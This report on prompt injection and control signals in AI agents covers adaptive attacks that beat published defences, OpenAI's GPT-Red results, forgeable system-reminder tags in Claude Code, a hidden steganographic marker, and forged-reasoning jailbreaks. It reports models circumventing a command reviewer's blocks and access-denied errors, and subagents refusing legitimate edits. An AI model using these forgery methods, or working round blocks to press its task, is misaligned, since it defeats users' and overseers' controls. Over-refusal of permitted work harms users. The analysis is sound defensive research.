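| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Search; the planted task posed as a necessary first step | Above 95% |
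| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | The same | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning; requests framed as fiction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against instructions in data | Reinforcement learning; imitation system instructions | Every case tried |
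| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against planted instructions | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | Search; texts that read like routine office notes | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | The same | The same | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | A second model must repeat a secret key while reading the text | Reinforcement learning; a quiet redefinition of the task | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
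| MELON | Runs the agent again on a harmless task and flags repeated tool calls | Search; instructions that apply only to the real task | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The benchmarks and base models vary from row to row, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. MetaSecAlign's results show how much the choice of attack matters, because AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded against it only 2% of the time.

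The attacks on StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions apart from data, are the most relevant to control signals. The attacker mostly beat StruQ by writing data that imitated system-level instructions. Many of the other successful texts that Nasr and colleagues print look like runtime output, such as an access policy notice, a debugging protocol or a synchronisation error. The attacker planted them in tool results, where some runtimes put their genuine notes. The attacker found this disguise by trying many, using a search that was not designed to forge runtime signals.

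GPT-5 Mini resisted better than the other base models. Without an added defence, AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against it, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases. Successful searches took a median of 58 queries. Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success rate to 47%, and Prompt Sandwiching lowered it only to 69%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these rates too.

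The researchers also ran a public contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. Participants wrote text for the tool results in 40 challenges and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it read the results. As a group, they beat all 40 challenges, including 29 scenarios that were also tested with the search attack. The search succeeded in 69% of those 29, and the best person to attempt them all succeeded in 75%.

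Most individual submissions failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2% or 0.3% succeeded, depending on how much reasoning the model did. The tables list a few pairings at 0.0%, including GPT-5 behind Protect AI's detector. Those zeros are hard to reconcile with attackers having beaten every pairing, unless the successes were rare enough to round to zero.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, not how hard it would be for an attacker to make it fail. Their attackers had generous budgets and feedback that a stranger sending one email wouldn't get. Even so, the results undermine the near-zero attack success rates that the defences' developers originally reported. The detectors also interfered with ordinary work. With Protect AI's detector in place, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary AgentDojo tasks, against 74% without it.

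Nasr and colleagues write, based on earlier research on image classifiers, that training against attacks helps only if the attacks keep adapting during training. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way with IH-Challenge, which made the model harder for paid human attackers to break. OpenAI has since applied the idea to its flagship models with far more computing power.

### OpenAI's published failure rates

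OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained together with a varied set of defender models. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a valid failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting while finishing their original task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find harder and more varied attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red broke nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used these attacks to train GPT-5.6.

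In a copy of an earlier public contest, GPT-Red's planted instructions worked against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Less than a year before, Nasr and colleagues had found that humans did better than an automated attacker, though both that attacker and the target were different.

OpenAI separates direct attacks, which come from the user, from indirect attacks, which a third party plants in material the agent reads. The failure rates below are averages over attempts, converted where necessary from the share of attempts the model resisted.

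| Model | Direct attacks that succeed | Indirect attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | – | 4.20% |

Some of these figures are better sourced than others. The 0.05% comes from OpenAI's own account of GPT-Red. The indirect rates for the GPT-5.6 models come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), a press report on an August update to the system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports the figure for Sol, because it describes a rise in robustness from 96.23% to 99.79%, and 96.23% robustness means a 3.77% failure rate.

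The GPT-6 Sol and Luna rates are the least reliably sourced. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, takes the indirect injection rates from a blog's reading of the system card. Cross dates the safety report to October 7, but the card's change log dates the appendix on these models to September 22. If the numbers are right, GPT-6 Sol resists users about as well as Astra but fails against planted instructions more than ten times as often.

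Direct attacks, which OpenAI labels instruction hierarchy violations, have nearly stopped working in its tests. But the attacker that produced the 0.05% figure also generated attacks used to train Sol. OpenAI held the test environments out of training, so the situations were new to Sol, but its training had included many attacks in the same style.

An older kind of test would not have revealed the 3.77%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an addendum on the version released in ChatGPT in August, reports a perfect 1.000 against known injections through connectors, the links between ChatGPT and other services. OpenAI dropped that test for Astra because recent models already scored at or near its maximum.

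The Astra card also includes a test by an outside company, Gray Swan, which runs public contests in attacking AI agents. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests, covering coding, computer use and other tool use, and estimated the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed. The estimate was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

Astra improved less here than in OpenAI's own tests, which showed an eighteenfold improvement. If the 15 attempts were independent, 8.5% would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt and 27.0% to about 2.1%, a three- to fourfold improvement. The two tests use different attacks, so their rates need not agree, but one obvious explanation is that Astra learned to resist GPT-Red more thoroughly than it learned to resist people. Gray Swan's attacks came from contests that were already over, so nobody in this test was adapting to Astra.

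Edelman and colleagues' rate for forged user messages on Claude Opus 5 is an outside figure, but it covers only one class of attack, so it doesn't belong in the same table.

OpenAI also tested whether its models obey a genuine message from the runtime when nobody is attacking. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews certain risky commands. If it blocks one, the agent receives a message with an explanation of the verdict and an instruction not to try anything substantially similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, nearly always by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs it exploited a weakness in how the review was set up. Astra neither tried to get around the block nor exploited the review's setup.

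Both models did worse with barriers from the working environment, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way around these in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that the situations were mostly low-stakes and that it built both tests after Astra's training had ended. On these numbers, Sol was about a hundred times more likely to defy a genuine runtime message to pursue its task than to give in to a single direct attack from GPT-Red, though the settings are too different for an exact comparison. A low rate of successful attacks clearly doesn't guarantee that a model will obey genuine runtime messages.

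### What repetition does to a small failure rate

The formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate per attempt, gives these chances for the two models with the best-supported rates:

| Attack | Rate per attempt | Chance within 20 attempts | Chance within 1,000 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, direct | 0.05% | 1% | 39% | 1,386 |
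| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect | 3.77% | 54% | Almost 100% | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra, direct | 0.01% | 0.2% | 10% | About 6,900 |
| GPT-6 Astra, indirect | 0.21% | 4% | 88% | 330 |

A program can easily make a thousand jailbreak attempts, which would take a person a long time to type. OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks that seek harmful help account for repetition by passing the model only if it withstands all n attempts in a given budget. OpenAI notes that large budgets also make the score noisier, because the grader has to judge every attempt correctly.

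Real attempts aren't independent, so the 54% estimate could be too high or too low. If Sol's 3.77% came from a few scenarios in which planted instructions always work, and they never work in the others, then an attacker making 20 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario would succeed 3.77% of the time, the same as with one attempt. For an attacker who only repeats the same attack, the true rate is presumably between 3.77% and 54%. Nasr and colleagues found a similar pattern, in that their search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries.

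An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can succeed much sooner than the formula predicts. OpenAI says one class of direct attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and now succeeds "below 10%" of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The true rate could be anywhere below 10%. If it were 9%, a user who had found this class would have an even chance of success after eight attempts, compared with 1,386 at the average rate of 0.05%. That average covers GPT-Red's whole mixture of attacks, but a sensible attacker would switch to the part that worked after noticing it.

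Account limits and monitoring help mainly because a failed attempt can lose the attacker an account. Suppose a monitor catches 5% of failed direct attacks and the provider closes the account at the first catch. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught is then p / (p + (1 − p)q), where p is the chance that a single attack works and q is the monitor's catch rate. With p at 0.05% and q at 5%, that is about 1%, whereas without the monitor an attacker who kept trying would eventually succeed. The 5% is invented for the example, but even a poor monitor greatly reduces the attacker's chances when each attack is unlikely to work. The attacker can respond by opening more accounts, and about 70 would restore an even chance.

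This calculation assumes that the attacker can't learn to evade the monitor. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, the search attacker could see the detectors' scores and adjust, but contestants who didn't know whether a detector was running also got past the detectors. Many of the successful texts didn't look harmful, so a detector could hardly have flagged them without flagging a lot of harmless text. Attackers can learn less from a monitor that runs out of sight and acts later, and such a monitor has more evidence because it uses an account's whole history.

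Closing accounts is less effective against indirect attacks, because the attacker doesn't need an account on the victim's system to plant text. One email can reach a thousand agents. If those agents run the same model with similar instructions, the email will tend to work on many of them or on almost none, so a successful one could do widespread damage.

An attacker can also practise on a simulation of the target, and a limit on attempts against the real system would not count those tries. OpenAI had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red refined its attacks on a simulation of the agent, then used them on the real machine. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

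## Reminders and hidden markers that Claude Code adds to the conversation

In most of OpenAI's tests, the instructions under attack are in a system or developer message, which users and third parties can't write to. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, puts many of its control signals in user messages and tool results, where an attacker may be able to add text. The runtime wraps each of these signals in `<system-reminder>` and `</system-reminder>` tags, which are ordinary text that anyone can type.

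Anthropic's documentation explains why Claude Code uses the tags and gives a few examples. Most other public knowledge about them comes from a leak in March 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), Anthropic accidentally included an internal debugging file in a routine update and exposed the program's full architecture. Outside analyses of that code describe the software as of that spring, and Anthropic may have changed it since.

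### Why reminders travel in messages

Claude Code sends the whole conversation with every call to the model. Prompt caching makes this affordable because the service stores its work on the beginning of a request and reuses it if the next request begins with exactly the same text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, reused tokens cost roughly 10% of the normal rate. If any of the stored text changes, the service has to reprocess everything after the change.

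Claude Code therefore orders text from most to least stable, starting with the core instructions and tool definitions, followed by the project's notes and then the conversation. Suppose the conversation has reached 100,000 tokens when the date changes. Putting the new date in the system prompt would mean paying full price for all 100,000. Adding a 50-token reminder at the end would cost about as much as 10,050 full-price tokens.

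Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code*, by the engineer Thariq Shihipar, confirms that cost determined the design. The team once broke its prompt cache by putting a detailed timestamp in the system prompt. It now sends updates like the current time in a system-reminder tag in the next user message or tool result.

Cost also shaped how Claude Code handles some restrictions. In plan mode, the agent should study the code and propose a plan without editing anything. Removing the editing tools would change the tool definitions at the start of the request, so Claude Code keeps every tool and sends the model a message telling it to explore, leave files alone, and call an exit tool when the plan is complete. This is a weaker restriction than removing the tools, because the model can still call them if it fails to follow the message or acts on a false notice that the instruction has expired.

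Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also adds text at the end of a turn. Willison, in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, describes a feature that keeps Codex working until it reaches a goal or uses up a token budget. The feature seems to work mainly through two prompts that the runtime inserts, one for continuing and one for the budget limit.

### What the reminders contain

*Context Compaction*, an outside analysis of Claude Code's source, describes about fifty types of reminder. The selection below shows how much their effects differ.

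| Occasion | What the reminder tells the model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a file outside Claude Code | The file's name and the changed lines, with a request not to undo the change unless the user asks | Informs and restricts |
| Each turn, if tracking is on | Tokens used, total and remaining | Informs |
| The date changes during a session | The new date, and an order not to mention this to the user | Informs and restricts |
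| A hook, a script that the user has set up, blocks an action | The script's error message | Restricts |
| The user turns on plan mode | How to plan | Restricts |
| Plan mode ends | The agent may now edit files and run tools | Loosens |

The runtime shortens reminders that it repeats. The full plan mode reminder takes up to about 500 tokens, and the short form takes about 20. Short stock phrases save money, but their wording doesn't change, so an attacker who has seen one can easily copy it.

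Some of this text arrives under a role that doesn't match its writer. amaljithkuttamath reports in *Claude Code Treats Its System Prompt Like Infrastructure* that Claude Code now sends its changing lists of available agents and commands as user messages wrapped in the tags. When a user attaches a file, the runtime writes an artificial call to the file-reading tool and an artificial result, so the file appears in the context as though the model had asked for it. The runtime writes this call under the assistant role, which should label the model's own words.

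Other reminders contain text that the runtime didn't write. Claude Code can connect to outside services through programs called MCP servers, which may supply their own instructions. *Transparency & Trust*, from the same site as *Context Compaction*, reports that Anthropic moved these instructions from the system prompt into reminders to protect the cache. The notice about an edited file also quotes the changed lines. An attacker who controls such a server or file wouldn't have to forge a tag, because the runtime would put a real one around the attacker's words. The code establishes that this route exists, but not how much authority a model gives to text that arrives this way.

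### What Anthropic tells the model about the tags

*System Rules* reproduces the relevant part of Claude Code's system prompt from the source code. In it, Anthropic tells the model that user messages and tool results may include system-reminder tags, which "contain information from the system" and have no direct relation to the messages or results in which they appear. Under the next rule, if the model suspects a prompt injection in outside data returned by a tool, it should tell the user before continuing.

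Without the point about unrelated messages, the model might think that the user or a web page wrote a note about the token budget. But that point also teaches the model to disregard where a tag appears, which is the one thing an attacker can't fake. The model is told both that tags come from the system and that it should be suspicious of tool results, and nothing in the prompt helps it decide whether a tag inside a downloaded web page came from the page or from the runtime.

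*Transparency & Trust* quotes the function that makes a reminder. The function wraps the text in an opening and a closing tag but adds no secret value or signature. A typed reminder with the same wording as a real one is therefore identical to it, and a model can't tell them apart without other evidence. This makes the tags weaker than special tokens, which typed text can't reproduce.

*Injection Attempts*, a page that draws on leaked Claude prompts, describes a simpler rule for Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Valid instructions come only from user messages outside tool results. If the agent finds instructions in a tool result, it should stop, show them to the user and ask whether to follow them. It should also distrust web text that claims to be a system message. Claude Code couldn't adopt this rule without changes, because its own reminders sometimes arrive in tool results.

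### Reminders from a classifier

Claude's chat product also adds reminders to conversations, often because of what the user wrote. If a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories, detects potentially harmful content, or if another condition applies, the product can send the model a reminder that the user doesn't normally see. Willison notes that Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its chat apps, but the wording of the reminders below comes from *Injection Attempts*.

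The page lists six reminders, which cover images, cyberattacks, possible manipulation, ethics, intellectual property and long conversations. The long-conversation reminder is mostly about manner and instructs Claude to avoid flattery and emojis, assess ideas critically, and watch for signs of mental health problems. The image reminder instructs Claude to give a one-sentence description if possible and not to identify people.

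According to the ethics reminder, it was triggered automatically and the user's message may be harmless, in which case Claude can proceed as normal. The stricter cyber warning tells Claude to be extremely cautious about code that could be used for malware, to decline such requests and to suggest alternatives, even if the request seems educational or the user insists.

The ethics reminder allows for the possibility that a request is harmless, so a persistent user can argue that hers is, and the model has to judge whether she is right. The cyber warning leaves much less room for that argument, but it also leaves the model little room to correct a false alarm. Developers who write such warnings have to decide how much the model should second-guess the classifier.

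### The one-way rule

In the system prompt quoted in *Injection Attempts*, Anthropic warns Claude that users can imitate its reminders by adding tagged text to the end of a message and even claiming that it comes from Anthropic. Anthropic also says it will never send reminders that reduce Claude's restrictions or ask it to act against its values, so Claude should be cautious about any tagged text in a user's message that calls for either.

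This one-way rule doesn't require the model to detect forgeries. Let A₀ be the set of things the model may do before any reminder arrives, and let Rᵢ be the set of things that the i-th reminder permits. A model that lets reminders only tighten its limits may do whatever lies in

A₀ ∩ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ.

Each extra reminder, real or forged, either shrinks this set or leaves it unchanged, so a user can't get anything outside A₀ by forging reminders. Guo and colleagues' rule for ranking instructions also works by shrinking a set, but it fails when the model attributes text to the wrong role. The one-way rule protects equally well no matter who wrote the reminder, as long as the model applies it.

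The rule is good for safety warnings but works less well for other signals, partly because the model has to recognise which ones loosen its limits. Suppose a web page contains a forged reminder with an order not to mention a change the agent is about to make. The order looks like a restriction because it forbids something, but it would help the attacker hide the change from the user. It would also resemble instructions in genuine reminders. Claude Code's reminder about a new date includes an order not to mention it, and the chat product's ethics reminder includes a request not to mention or respond to the reminder directly.

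The formula is also limited to permissions. A forged reminder can contain a false fact, such as a wrong date or a false claim that the budget is exhausted, with no request to lift a restriction.

Claude Code can't follow the strict one-way rule, because some of its genuine reminders restore permissions. When plan mode ends, the runtime sends a notice that the model can make edits, run tools and take actions. A model that ignored every notice loosening its restrictions would never leave plan mode. *System Rules* contains no one-way rule, which makes sense for this program but leaves the model without that protection against a forged exit notice.

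A weaker version would fit Claude Code better. Reminders could lift a restriction that an earlier reminder had imposed, but could never take the model beyond A₀. A forged exit notice could then end plan mode early but couldn't authorise the agent to delete a database that was off limits from the start. The runtime can enforce part of this limit. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks the user's rules for particular commands when the model attempts a call, so a command may still be blocked even if the model acts on a forged reminder.

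None of this prevents an override. The one-way rule covers reminders that would loosen the model's limits, but a user can attempt an override without sending such a reminder. She can accept that a genuine warning came from Anthropic and argue that it doesn't apply to her case.

### Restrictions that stop legitimate work

Reminders can still restrict what an agent may do, so they can also restrict it too much. Users of Claude Code 2.1.111 reported that subagents refused legitimate edits after receiving a reminder about malware. A subagent is a helper that the main agent starts for part of a task, with its own conversation, system prompt and tools. The subagents may have refused because they had seen too little of the wider conversation to judge that the work was harmless. These reports don't establish how often this happened.

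The reminder was genuine and added a restriction, so it was consistent with a one-way rule, but it could still stop a programmer from fixing her own code. The rule makes the model less likely to do something it shouldn't, but also more likely to fail to do something it should.

An attacker who can write to a file in a project could exploit this by planting an imitation warning. An agent that believed the warning might refuse to work on the file. This would give the attacker no data and no control over the agent, so it is much less useful than a forged permission. But if the file contains a security flaw that the attacker hopes to keep using, the refusal would help by leaving the flaw unrepaired.

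Automatic warnings can also misfire when no one is attacking, and a larger share of them are false alarms when harmful messages are rare. As an invented example, suppose one message in a thousand is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million messages, it would flag 900 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 92% of its reminders would be mistaken. A classifier for rare events will produce mostly false alarms unless its error rate on harmless messages is lower than the share of harmful ones. If the model treats each reminder as an order to refuse, nearly all the resulting refusals will be mistakes. This favours the wording of the ethics reminder, even though a persuasive user could exploit it.

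### System messages instead of tags

Anthropic's newer mechanism, the mid-conversation system message, gives runtimes a better place for reminders. It preserves the cache as a tag does, because the new text comes at the end. But a user can't create a system message by typing, as long as the developer's software keeps the roles apart. Amazon's *Mid-conversation system messages* lists Claude Opus 4.8 and the Claude 5 family as supporting these messages on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models.

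Claude Code may be moving in this direction. Its caching documentation calls a notice about a changed file a system-reminder, and elsewhere lists file-change notices among the "system context" that the program appends during a conversation. These could be one mechanism or two that exist side by side.

A system message protects only the label, so the developer still has to check the text inside it. Anthropic warns against putting tool output, retrieved documents or web content directly into a system message, because that text would then have the operator's authority. Moving Claude Code's reminders into system messages unchanged would go against this advice whenever a reminder quotes an edited file or includes an MCP server's instructions.

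The messages can also grant permission. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* suggests using them to give standing consent to an expensive feature, with a short reminder every several turns and a notice when the consent ends. This use is legitimate, and a strict one-way rule would prevent it, but granting permission is much safer in a channel that users can't write to.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are trained to resist injections in tool results, and Anthropic cautions that they can treat a genuine system message as untrusted text and ignore it if it comes right after a tool result. With these models, developers should therefore put anything the user typed while the agent was working in the user message. Anthropic still recommends a separate system message for the runtime's own notices.

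IH-Challenge training raised the worry that a model taught to ignore planted instructions might also ignore genuine notes in tool results. These two Claude models have a related problem with a more trusted kind of message. The message has the right role, but the models can mistake it for an injection because it appears next to a tool result. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happens.

Whether Claude follows a runtime message also depends on its wording. Anthropic advises developers to state facts, such as the remaining budget, and to avoid telling the model to ignore the user. Claude is trained to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, even in the system role. This protects users from a hostile developer, but it also means that the right label doesn't guarantee that Claude will follow a runtime message.

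A runtime can now enforce some restrictions by removing tools instead of instructing the model not to use them. In April, Shihipar advised developers never to remove a tool during a session, because doing so would reset the cache. A beta feature now lets them remove a tool mid-session without resetting it. Developers could use this to build a planning mode that removes the editing tools from the model's list.

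### The date line with a hidden code

On June 30, 2026, a developer who publishes as Thereallo (2026) reported that Claude Code version 2.1.196 could alter the punctuation in the sentence that gives the model today's date. The altered sentence looked normal and meant the same thing, but its characters encoded information about the user's setup. Hiding a message inside ordinary text like this is called steganography.

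The code ran only if the user had set a custom address for Claude Code's requests. Companies do this for ordinary reasons, such as tracking costs or inspecting traffic at their own gateway, but people who resell access to Claude can use the same setting. Claude Code compared the server's name with a list of about 147 domains and a list of 11 keywords associated with AI laboratories, then used the result to choose which apostrophe to put in "Today's".

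| The server's name | The apostrophe in "Today's" |
|---|---|
| Matches neither list | Plain apostrophe |
| Matches a listed domain | Right single quotation mark |
| Contains a listed keyword | Modifier letter apostrophe |
| Matches both lists | Modifier letter prime |

The program also replaced the hyphens in the date with slashes if the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi. Four apostrophe variants and two date formats make eight combinations, or three bits of information. The security company Malwarebytes pointed out that the sentence still looked normal to users and to most developers reading logs.

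The evidence for the client's behaviour is strong. According to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained*, the security researcher Adnane Khan independently confirmed it in three versions of the program. It is less certain what happened to the marker after it left the user's computer. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did*, a security vendor's analysis, considers it reasonable to infer that Anthropic's servers read the marker, but nobody outside the company has seen the server code. Penligent found no evidence that the mechanism stole credentials, uploaded files or let anyone run commands on a user's machine.

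Anthropic's Shihipar confirmed on X that the team had added the code in March as an experiment to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation (Ars Technica, 2026). Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. In February, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

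Anthropic said it would remove the code and released version 2.1.197 on July 1. Agentpedia notes that the public list of changes doesn't mention the removal. It also first finds the code in version 2.1.91, from around April 3, slightly later than Shihipar's date.

The marker was almost certainly intended for a program at Anthropic, and the model received it only because the date sentence was a convenient place to hide it. It wasn't meant to steer the model, so it wasn't strictly a control signal, but it does show how well a runtime can protect text by keeping its meaning secret.

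The marker was weak from the start. With a custom address, the request goes first to the gateway's operator, who can read and rewrite it. If that operator was a reseller the marker was supposed to expose, the marker could survive only while the reseller saw no reason to inspect an apostrophe. Once Thereallo had published the analysis, an operator could restore the plain characters with a search-and-replace, or insert a different code to make the traffic look like someone else's.

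Anthropic had disguised the two lists with a simple encoding, but every copy of Claude Code included the instructions for decoding them. The marker stayed secret for about three months, if Agentpedia's date for the first version is right. Anthropic may well have caught some resellers with it in that time. Thereallo noted that a determined reseller could also have avoided it by changing the server's name or the time zone, or by modifying the program. Legitimate users who didn't know about the marker were the least likely to evade it.

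The same objection would apply to a runtime that tried to authenticate its reminders with an unusual apostrophe. Forgeries would fail only until someone noticed the apostrophe and copied it. A secret value that changes each session is a sounder design, because knowing the method doesn't reveal the next value.

### GPT-5's hidden system prompt

OpenAI gave GPT-5 a prompt that it did not disclose. In August 2025, Willison asked the model for the current date through the API, without supplying a date or a system prompt, and it answered correctly. He then added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, and it gave the correct date in French. His prompt had evidently not replaced whatever text contained the date.

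Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what appears to be the rest. According to this text, the model is working through an API and software may need to parse its output. The text also sets the desired level of detail to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison couldn't confirm the text, but he thought it was probably accurate because similar wording had leaked from ChatGPT before. When he asked GPT-5 about the detail setting by name, it answered about 3 out of 10.

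Users of both products could reasonably complain that a company was adding text to their requests without telling them. But OpenAI wrote its hidden prompt for the model to act on, so it didn't have to stay secret to work, and the date in it was just as useful to the model after a blogger found it. If Willison is right that the prompt outranks a developer's instructions, it does so because of its role, which a developer can't get by copying its text.

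Exposure helps a forger imitate the style of OpenAI's real messages, but the forger would gain little in this case. According to the extracted text, the level of detail is only a default, and the model should defer to any developer or user who asks for a different length.

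## How models judge who is speaking: the role confusion experiments

If a model judges messages only by their role labels, a forger gains nothing by copying the style of a genuine system message. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models do this by looking inside open models for signs of which role they assign to each token, since behaviour alone often can't distinguish a forgery from an override. They found that style usually outweighs the label. In what they call role confusion, text from an untrusted source gets the authority of a more trusted role by sounding like it.

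### Building a role probe

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, known as the token's hidden state. A role probe is a simple classifier that predicts a token's role from its hidden state. For a hidden state h, the probe gives role r the probability

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(wₛ · h + bₛ),

where the sum runs over all the roles, and training sets the weights w and b. Ye and colleagues used five roles: system, user, assistant, tool, and the model's own reasoning, which many recent models write in a separate section before they answer. They call the probability of the reasoning role CoTness, after "chain of thought", and name the others in the same way (Userness, Toolness and so on).

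Ye and colleagues trained the probe on 250 passages for each model, taken from the kind of general text used in pretraining. They wrapped every passage in each of the five sets of tags. Only the tags differed between the five copies, so the probe could learn only how the tags alter the hidden states of the words between them. Real conversations would have made poor training material because style varies with the tags. User messages, for example, tend to be questions or requests, so a probe could score well by learning what a question looks like.

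The researchers took two further precautions to keep the probes from relying on shortcuts. They left the tags' own tokens out of the training data, since a probe could have recognised them. They also added random filler to equalise positions, because in some chat templates the final answer always follows a block of reasoning and so starts later. They accepted a probe only if it was accurate on new neutral passages and on real conversations, which it had not been trained on.

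### One conversation under three sets of tags

Ye and colleagues then took a short conversation about growing tomatoes, in which gpt-oss-20b had reasoned before each answer. They ran it through the model with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside a single user message. The table gives the average probe readings.

| Text | Reading | Correct tags | No tags | All tagged as user |
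|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| The user's questions | Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| The model's answers | Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The probes were trained only on the effect of tags, yet removing the tags barely changed their readings. When everything was tagged as user text, the reasoning still scored only 2% on Userness. Ye and colleagues conclude that writing in the style of reasoning shifts the hidden states in the same direction as real reasoning tags do, and shifts them further.

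Some cues are as small as a missing space. In gpt-oss-20b, reasoning begins directly after a tag, so its first word has no space before it. This makes it a different token from the same word in mid-sentence, and that token alone strongly raises CoTness.

Because one conversation about tomatoes is weak evidence, the researchers repeated the test on 200 conversations and four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. This time they put the users' messages inside tool tags, as happens when a web page contains a command that reads like a user's. The tags lowered Userness only from 84–99.7% to 76–88%, and Toolness stayed below 20%, so the messages still registered mainly as user text.

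These tests put tags and style in conflict, so they don't show that models ignore tags when style gives no clue. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) placed identical text in an assistant, user or system message in 25 open models. In 13 of them, the hidden states for the assistant version were clearly different from those for the other two. Seven of the 13, including gpt-oss-20b, could also identify their own messages when asked.

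Li and colleagues then edited the hidden states of six of those seven models. Along a few directions in each layer, they replaced the values for the model's own message with those the same text had as a user message. All six models then almost entirely stopped claiming the message as their own. Tags therefore causally affect gpt-oss-20b, the model behind the 85% readings. But twelve of the 25 models had no such internal mark. Edelman and colleagues tested content and message structure separately and found that models use both, in proportions that vary by model.

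### Forged reasoning

If style determines which role a model perceives, an attacker could write text that the model trusts as if it were its own conclusions. Ye and colleagues had a second model write fake reasoning that imitated the target model's style and concluded that a harmful request was acceptable. They added this reasoning to the request and sent both in a single message, with no retries. The requests were the 313 in StrongREJECT, a standard set for testing jailbreaks.

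Success rates were 0–4% without the forgery, for both the bare requests and the standard jailbreaks reported in OpenAI's model cards. The forgery raised them to 17–52% on the three sizes of GPT-5 and above 80% on o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models.

A persuasive argument could in principle explain this, which would make it an override. To check, Ye and colleagues replaced the plausible justifications with absurd ones, such as the colour of the user's shirt. The success rate was 60% with absurd reasons and 63% with plausible ones, a smaller gap than we would expect if the model were weighing a stranger's argument.

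The paper's main causal evidence is a style ablation, in which another model rewrote each forgery to keep its argument but remove the vocabulary and sentence structure typical of the target model's reasoning. The average attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In an extended write-up from June 2026, Ye and colleagues add that changing one two-word phrase lowered success by 19%.

The probe scores changed along with the behaviour. In gpt-oss-20b, the forgeries averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the rewritten versions of the forgeries.

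The rewriting shows that style causes success, but it doesn't fully establish how. In training, text in this style that ends in approval presumably preceded compliance most of the time, so a model could have learned to continue the pattern without judging who wrote the text. The fall in CoTness supports the role explanation, though the change in wording could have affected CoTness and success separately.

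The attack worked on agents as well. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a web page containing a planted command to upload a file of secrets. In 100 attacks on each model, the command alone succeeded 0–2% of the time, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it reached 26%. With forged reasoning added to the page, the success rate rose to 56–70% on every model.

### Whether confusion predicts success

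The probes can score an attack before the model starts its answer, so Ye and colleagues could test whether the scores predict if the attack will succeed. They pooled the 313 forgeries with their 313 rewritten versions and sorted all 626 into groups by CoTness. Attacks in the lowest group succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 90% in the highest.

That curve is weaker evidence than it looks. The rewritten versions have both lower CoTness and lower success, so pooling them with the originals would make the curve rise steeply even if CoTness didn't predict success within either set.

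The agent experiment is better designed. Ye and colleagues put one command, always worded the same way, into 212 framings, some of which made a claim about who was speaking, and hid the resulting texts in Wikipedia articles. They measured the Userness of the command alone. Over 1,000 trials on gpt-oss-20b, the attack's success rate rose from 2% in the lowest-Userness group to 70% in the highest.

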